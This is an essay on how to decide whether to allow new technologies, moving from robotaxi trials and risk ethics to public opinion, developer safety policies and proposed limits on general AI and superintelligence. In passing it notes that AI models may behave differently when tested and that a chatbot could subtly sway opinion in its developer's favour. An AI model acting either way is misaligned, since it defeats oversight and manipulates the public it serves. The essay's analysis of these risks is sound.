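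Suppose a city allows a new company 5 million miles, little more than Waymo drives in a week, and agrees in advance to stop the trial at 13 injury crashes. At the IIHS estimate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 7.5 over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would reach 13 about 4% of the time, and a fleet twice as dangerous about 72% of the time. If nobody stopped the more dangerous fleet, it would cause about 7.5 extra injury crashes over the trial, a real but limited harm. The city could also ask residents what they thought at the end of the trial, when they would have experience to base their opinions on.

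The weakness of deploying in stages is that each stage adds riders and employees who would lose something if the service stopped. Setting the limit before the trial makes it harder to change later.

### Risk to people who didn't choose it

Staging limits the risk to bystanders but doesn't justify imposing that risk on them. Requiring everyone's consent can't solve this, because people would block each other until hardly anyone could do anything. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) points out that under such a rule, anyone in a town could veto another person's driving there, and the driver could veto a neighbour's coal fire.

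He starts instead from a right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden, and asks what could override it. He reaches his answer by fixing problems in a series of rules.

| Nobody may be exposed to a risk unless… | Problem |
|---|---|
| its benefits to anyone outweigh it | A factory may endanger its neighbours if the rest of the country gains enough |
| its benefits to her outweigh it | Nearly all driving stops, since a stranger's trip does nothing for her |
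| as above, or several people share the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | Drivers may trade risks with each other, but people can't trade different kinds of risk |
| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class may do all the dangerous work if it is slightly better off than it would be outside society |
| that system is also equitable | Hansson's proposal, which he calls preliminary |

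Under Hansson's criterion, a regulator has to justify a risk to each person exposed to it. Showing that total benefits outweigh total harms is not enough. If robotaxis replace worse drivers on a cyclist's route, she faces less danger than before and has little reason to object on safety grounds. But she could fairly object if a company tested new software in her neighbourhood and ran its proven version in richer ones, even if crashes fell across the city.

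Ordinary traffic only partly meets the criterion. Most people both impose and bear the risks of driving, but a reviewer on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, notes that some people walk and never drive, which makes them more vulnerable. Robotaxis make the exchange less equal, because the company that puts the car on the road can't be physically injured. The company could still offer something in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk says that a fair system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disability, so a city might require wheelchair-accessible cars.

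The main objection to Hansson's criterion is that it is vague. Two honest officials could agree on every crash figure and still disagree about whether the system is equitable. Judging equity takes more than safety data, and the people exposed to the risk are likely to know things about their streets that officials don't.

### What a rider agrees to

A passenger who knows a self-driving taxi service's crash record and still takes a ride has accepted the risk. For this principle, Scharpf cites the Roman legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, meaning that someone who has consented can't claim damages. If riders know the risks and have another way to travel, their consent is a good reason for a regulator not to refuse to allow a service merely because they might be hurt. Their consent doesn't excuse a company that hid a fault, and it doesn't apply to a cyclist in the next lane.

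*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) presents a method for sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then checking for troubling combinations of these roles. The example below applies the method to a robotaxi service.

| | Exposed to crashes | Benefits from the service | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Yes | Yes | About her own trip |
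| Cyclist | Yes | If the streets get safer | No |
| Taxi driver | Yes | If the streets get safer, but may lose income | No |
| Company | No | Yes | Within its permit |

The rider benefits from the vehicle, decides to use it, and is exposed to its risks, which is why her consent settles so much of her own case. The company also benefits and decides, but it is not exposed to those risks. The cyclist is exposed to them and has no say in the decision, however many riders are satisfied, so someone who answers to the cyclist has to be able to refuse or restrict the company.

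### Between the two gates

Several positions combine safety with acceptance. One treats demonstrated safety as necessary but not sufficient, so a safe fleet may still have to meet other conditions. Another judges acceptance by the decisions of elected bodies instead of by surveys, as Sweden does with municipal councils. A third lets regulators decide on safety and uses acceptance research only to find concerns they should address, so the public has no veto. Stilgoe and Cohen's call for governance "in dialogue" would fit any of them.

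Two hypothetical services show how much the choice between acceptance and demonstrated safety matters. In one city, a company with a record like Waymo's applies to drive 20 million miles a year, and 60% of residents oppose it. If its cars replaced average human drivers mile for mile, the city could expect about 13 injury crashes a year over that distance, instead of 30 by the IIHS benchmark or 75 by Waymo's benchmark. In another city, 70% of residents support a new company whose cars have driven 500,000 miles with no injury crash. By the IIHS benchmark, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, and one twice as dangerous would have a 23% chance.

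| Rule | Safer service, 60% opposed | Popular service, safety unproven |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must support it | Refuse | Allow |
| It must have proved safer than human drivers | Allow | Refuse for now |
| It must meet both conditions | Refuse | Refuse for now |
| It must prove safe, then win a council vote | Council decides | Refuse for now |
| Safety decides, and surveys identify concerns | Allow, with conditions | Refuse for now |
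| It must belong to a fair system of risk | Allow if residents share the gains fairly | Allow only a small trial with the risk fairly shared |

Whether to allow the safer but unpopular service should depend on why people oppose it. If most of the 60% think the cars crash more than human drivers, they are mistaken about a fact, and refusing the service would lead to injuries they want to prevent. If they object to lost jobs or more traffic, they may understand the crash record and still not want the cars. A poll that records only "oppose" can't distinguish these cases, and a safety gate would approve the service in both.

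An elected council can do better than either, because it can ask for reasons and bargain over them. It might approve the service with a cap on the fleet and a fee to retrain drivers. It might also refuse, through misjudgement or under pressure from a well-organised minority, and some people would be hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided. That decision could still be legitimate. John Rawls thought that legitimacy demanded less than justice, so institutions could be unjust and still legitimate. The voters could replace the council at the next election, and the company could apply again.

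Basing the decision on demonstrated safety, and using surveys to identify concerns, would prevent those injuries. But residents would depend on officials to act on those concerns, which British officials did only to a limited extent after their dialogue. This rule is easier to defend if an elected body can overrule the regulator.

Majority support doesn't justify approving the popular but unproven service. The 70% who support it can accept the risk for themselves when they ride, but not for the other 30% or for children who can't vote. Safety therefore differs from jobs, fares and street space, which a majority may trade against each other within limits. A city that wanted the service could check the company's engineering and its tests with safety drivers, then offer it the capped trial of 5 million miles. The trial would end if the cars had 13 injury crashes, however popular they were.

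## Does the same answer hold for general AI systems?

Driverless cars reached the public one city at a time, after officials approved them. General AI models, which can answer questions, write, program and carry out tasks on a computer, reached the public all at once. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing a regulator's permission, and more than a billion people now use AI. The argument over public acceptance covers both the models already in use and the more capable ones companies plan to build.

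In the February 2026 Pew survey, Bishop found that 5% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 49% used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most people were wary of both technologies, but nearly ten times as many used chatbots as had ridden in a driverless car.

### What Americans say about AI

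The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five other surveys, including the Pew poll from June and the Quinnipiac poll in the table below.

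| Survey (2026) | Question | Negative | Positive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Pace of development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow | 27% about right |
| Pew, February | Pace of development | 63% too fast | 2% too slow | 19% about right |
| Pew, June | Concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | |
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
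| Pew, February | Effect on the respondent | 31% | 23% | 27% |

All five surveys in Roser's comparison found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's June figures and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Much of the difference comes from Pew's middle option, which more than a third of respondents chose. A rule that allowed AI only while critics outnumbered supporters by less than two to one would therefore allow it under Quinnipiac's figures but not under Pew's.

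Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join online may be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

He also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That reads a little too much into the answer, because someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger she thinks very unlikely, and the question itself suggested the danger to her. Still, 38% said they were very concerned, and the wording alone probably doesn't explain so large a share.

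The questions about pace come closest to something a government could act on, and their results are fairly steady. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast". But the answer doesn't show what people want to slow down. They may be thinking of homework, their jobs or machines that nobody can switch off. AP-NORC's questions about priorities help a little. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many say the same about protecting workers. About half say so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

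### Use without approval

This resembles the early years of robotaxis, when ridership grew quickly while most Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding. But people who have ridden in a driverless car are much more favourable than people who haven't, whereas higher use of AI often goes with lower approval. Among Americans, 57% of those under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

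The largest cross-country study found something similar over time. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. They compared the results from 17 of those countries with a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Use of AI at work had risen, but people in most of the 17 countries had become less willing to rely on it. In Brazil, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. The two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show that using AI made anyone trust it less. But they are evidence against the expectation that distrust fades as a technology becomes familiar.

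Other evidence supports that expectation. A Gallup and Microsoft study of 37 countries found that people who used AI more often tended to trust it more. A senior Gallup scientist told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that the biggest unanswered question was whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use. The study was also limited to whether people trusted AI to give accurate information. A person could trust a chatbot's recipes and still fear what AI will do to her profession.

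In the American data, some people who use AI must also be wary of it. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, must be in both groups. The true share is probably much higher.

One explanation is that people judge AI differently as users and as citizens. They expect it to be worse for society than for themselves. In a Pew survey, 30% of Americans said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. Another explanation is that many people can't easily avoid AI. A robotaxi passenger has to order the car, but AI summaries appear at the top of a search page whether or not anyone asked for them. In Pew's survey, 60% read these summaries and another 10% weren't sure. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of people used social media, while 47% didn't know it relied on AI. Half of employees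 felt they would be left behind at work if they didn't use AI.

However, a quarter of American adults use chatbots for fun, which nobody requires them to do. Use has also grown too quickly for employers and search engines alone to explain it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Use on that scale is good evidence that people find the tools worth having, but it does little to show that they agree to the next, more powerful ones, because a person who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter hasn't been asked about those.

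### Which AI do people accept?

Surveys of driverless cars are less reliable when respondents picture different vehicles. "AI" covers far more than "driverless car" does, and researchers have often left respondents to decide what it means. *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?* (Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) reviewed 60 studies of whether users accept AI, drawn from 7,912 search results. In 38 of them, the researchers did not define AI for participants, and 31 of the papers did not define it for readers either. Companies apply the label to both smart fridges and autonomous cars, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that we can't fully tell whether people accept real AI or their own idea of it.

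When Pew asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Suppose 90% of people would accept a chatbot and 10% would accept a Terminator. If 8% of respondents had the robot in mind and everyone else the chatbot, the acceptance score would be:

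*0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 10% ≈ 84%*

If a popular film raised the share of people thinking of robots to 20%, the score would fall to 74%, even though nobody had changed their view of either machine.

Kelly and colleagues also defined acceptance as willingness or intention to use, buy or try something, so the 60 studies they reviewed have the same problem as the research on cars, which is that intentions can differ from behaviour. They note that acceptance can be involuntary, as when a bank's chatbot presents itself as a human agent and the customer never learns otherwise. They searched for studies in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so the review covers an earlier generation of systems.

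Gillespie and colleagues did better by giving respondents a definition and then randomly assigning each person to answer about AI in general or about one of three uses (generating content, healthcare, or hiring and promotion). Overall, 72% accepted the use of AI, though most people reported only low or moderate acceptance, and 54% were wary of trusting it. A minister could truthfully cite this study to say that nearly three-quarters of people accept AI, and an opponent could cite it to say that most are wary of trusting it.

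Even the ranking of countries can change with the question. Gillespie and colleagues list Egypt among six countries with consistently high use, trust and acceptance of AI. In Gallup's study, Egypt, the United States and Palestine were the only three countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. The surveys were more than a year apart, and the Gillespie survey asked about trust while Gallup asked about emotions. The Gillespie survey was also online, and half of its respondents worldwide had a university education. The Netherlands, which KPMG once ranked as the country readiest for driverless cars, had the lowest regular use of AI of the 47 countries in the Gillespie survey, at 43%.

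Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that public opinion of AI depends heavily on how it is used. People tend to support AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis and to be more sceptical of AI used for surveillance. A single score for AI would average these opinions together. The studies barely covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, even though the argument over public permission is fiercest there.

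### A robotaxi and a general model

If public acceptance is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy AI, the obvious alternative is to count the harm a system causes and compare it with the harm people cause. This worked reasonably well for Waymo, but it is much harder to do for general models.

| | Robotaxi | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry passengers on mapped streets | Whatever users ask for |
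| Human benchmark | Crash rate of drivers on the same streets | Different for each task, and missing for some |
| Unit of harm | Crashes per million miles | None that covers fraud, bad advice and stolen data alike |
| Who notices | Police, insurers, the people in the other car | Often nobody, or only the user |
| Worst plausible event | A crash that kills several people | Possibly something with no precedent |
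| Recall | Cars off the road within days | Easy if the company runs the model, impossible once people have downloaded it |

The gap is smallest for narrow uses. A hospital that wants AI to read scans can run a trial in which some patients' scans go to doctors alone and others to doctors with AI, then count the missed cancers in each group. A regulator could treat this use much as it treats a robotaxi service. But the same model may also write software, advise teenagers and search for flaws in a bank's network, and good results on scans are no evidence about those uses.

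For the worst harms, counting fails altogether. Suppose society would tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe caused by AI. By the formula that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars, the years without a catastrophe needed for 95% confidence would be:

*N = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 30,000 years*

A billion users don't shorten the wait the way a large fleet does. They mostly use the same few models, so a flaw in one model is shared by everyone who uses it, and a fault that matters only when a model controls something important won't appear while it helps with homework. A capped trial wouldn't limit the damage either, because although a city can agree to stop a robotaxi trial at 13 injury crashes, there is no sensible number of catastrophes to allow before stopping a trial of a general AI system.

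This argument shows that a clean record can't prove the risk is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. People disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is, and the lack of a record doesn't settle that disagreement.

### What developers use instead

The leading developers have written policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. In outline, the developer names the abilities it considers most dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and describes a capability threshold at which each would become a serious danger. It tests its models, and if one passes a threshold, the developer has to put specified safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security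 against theft of the model.

Anthropic had to apply its policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it added the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

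In RAND's terms this is mostly a process approach to safety, with thresholds for ability in place of thresholds for harm. Its advantage is that a developer can test for a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. But tests can miss an ability that a skilled user would draw out with better instructions, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Filters that stop most people may not stop the most determined. The frameworks cover only dangers that somebody thought to list. They also do not usually put a number on the risk that remains after safeguards, so they do not address how safe is safe enough, the question that survey respondents and engineers have argued over for cars.

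The developer also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Waymo's crash data, which outsiders could check, eventually confirmed much of what the company had predicted through its own process. Outsiders can't check a safeguard against a catastrophe in this way unless the safeguard fails.

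### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, were among those who signed.

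This is the strictest kind of deployment gate. It comes earlier than any that governments have set for cars, because it applies to building the system as well as releasing it. It also requires the system to be both proven safe and accepted by the public.

The case for including the public is stronger here than it was for robotaxis. A cyclist who dislikes driverless cars can, with some difficulty, move to a town without them, and her council may be able to bargain over the terms, but nobody could move away from superintelligence. If it went badly, people who had never used AI would suffer with everyone else, without having had a say. Even if it went well, scientists could confirm only that it was controllable. They have no special standing to decide whether people want to live in a world where machines do most of the important work, or who should control those machines.

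Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, replied that a demand this vague can't be turned into law. He also objected that somebody would have to build superintelligence to show it was safe, which would probably mean giving one authorised body a monopoly that he thought dangerous in itself. Another common objection is that a ban in one country would let another take the lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

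The point about proof involves the same circularity that arises with cars. Staged trials help less with superintelligence, because researchers would have to rely on results from weaker systems holding for a much stronger one. Supporters can answer that if a system can't be shown to be safe without risking everybody, that is a reason for caution and doesn't give anyone the right to go ahead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, it resembles the licensing of medicines more than a ban. But a regulator can only run such a licensing system if somebody specifies what would count as passing.

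### How would anyone measure buy-in?

The statement doesn't specify whose agreement counts, how much is enough or who would measure it. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who might later agree to development with people who have already rejected it, so a future poll would need to count the two groups separately.

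The result could depend on whose acceptance counts. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. The United States was among the exceptions, and many of the companies closest to building superintelligence are American. If the world's majority decided, people elsewhere could approve a project that most Americans opposed. If every country had a veto, as Swedish municipalities have over nuclear waste, one government could block the project for everyone. Gallup also asked about AI in general, so its results don't show support for superintelligence.

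Opinion polls would struggle with the subject in any case. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI makes people more hopeful or more worried about the future, the responses were much more complicated than the question. Ipsos found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness across 32 countries, and Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that, increasingly, the same people feel both. A yes-or-no poll would make each of them choose one side.

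A robotaxi company can buy advertisements, but an AI company's chatbot may be talking with hundreds of millions of the people whose agreement the company needs. A chatbot that described superintelligence a little more favorably than the evidence supports could move public opinion by several points, and the effect would be hard to detect. Anyone measuring public acceptance fairly would have to check what the chatbot had been telling people.

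A decision by accountable bodies would be a better test than a poll. It could be a vote in a legislature after public hearings, or a treaty that several legislatures ratify. Citizens' panels could work out conditions beforehand, as the British dialogue on automated vehicles did. These methods are slow, which people who want superintelligence soon will see as a defect. Trust in these bodies is also low. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Leaving the decision to companies is no more popular, since about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop AI responsibly.

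### Limits that companies would agree

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something that sounds similar but works differently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". As Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI labs would agree on a limit and would have to have safeguards in place before each step beyond it.

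The Statement on Superintelligence starts from a prohibition that the public and scientists could lift. Altman and Brockman start from continued building, which they call imperative, with pauses along the way. Under their plan, competing labs would agree with each other, but that is not consent from the people who bear the risk. Unlike the statement, their proposal has a possible numerical measure. A week earlier, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported Jakub Pachocki's suggestion that the industry use perplexity as a shared measure.

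Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage the model hasn't seen and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of *n* words:

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the probability were one half, the perplexity would be 2. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no lab's model could go below without the agreed safeguards.

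Unlike public acceptance, the number is easy to calculate and compare across companies. But it measures only one ability, and it doesn't measure harm. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions. The limit is roughly like regulating robotaxis by the quality of their cameras. Better cameras matter, but a company could meet the rule and still write dangerous software.

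### Arrangements with the US government

The American government has so far relied mostly on agreements with AI companies. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of one of its models in June at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, argued that the result amounted to a licensing system.

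In September, according to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Outside auditors would fill one of the gaps in the developers' own frameworks by checking whether each company had done as it promised, but they would be checking against standards that the public had little part in writing.

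California's regulators overrode San Francisco's objections to robotaxis, but they published their reasons, so residents could see which rule to try to change. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. The government may have good reasons to keep some test results secret, since details of how a model could help with an attack might help an attacker. It is harder to see why the conditions for release should be secret. Unless those conditions are public, outsiders can't judge whether release decisions are based on safety, and elected representatives can't easily correct decisions that aren't.

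### What people could vote on

Voters did get a direct say on one part of the AI industry, the data centres full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, people in 10 US states voted on 41 local data-centre measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

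An opinion poll could have suggested a different outcome. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people said they would support a new data centre in their area and 28% said they would oppose it. Support fell to 23% when the question added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50 a month. The ballot results look much more like the answers to the questions that included a price. Unlike people answering the poll's first question, voters deciding on a real building in their own town had reason to think about the price.

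The places that voted weren't typical, though. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and many more towns, and a measure to restrict data centres tends to reach the ballot where people have already organised against one. The forty-odd defeats are strong evidence that local opposition can win, but we can infer little from them about what the average American town would decide.

Like Östhammar's decision on nuclear waste, these votes concerned a particular place and had consequences. They also forced voters to choose between stated benefits and drawbacks, which national polls on AI can't do. But voters decided only where the computers go, not which models will run on them or what those models will be allowed to do. A company refused in one county can build in another, and the town that refused it will get the same chatbots and risks as everyone else. A voter who cared only about her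 electricity bill and one who wanted to stop superintelligence would have marked the same box, and no ballot that day included a question about superintelligence.
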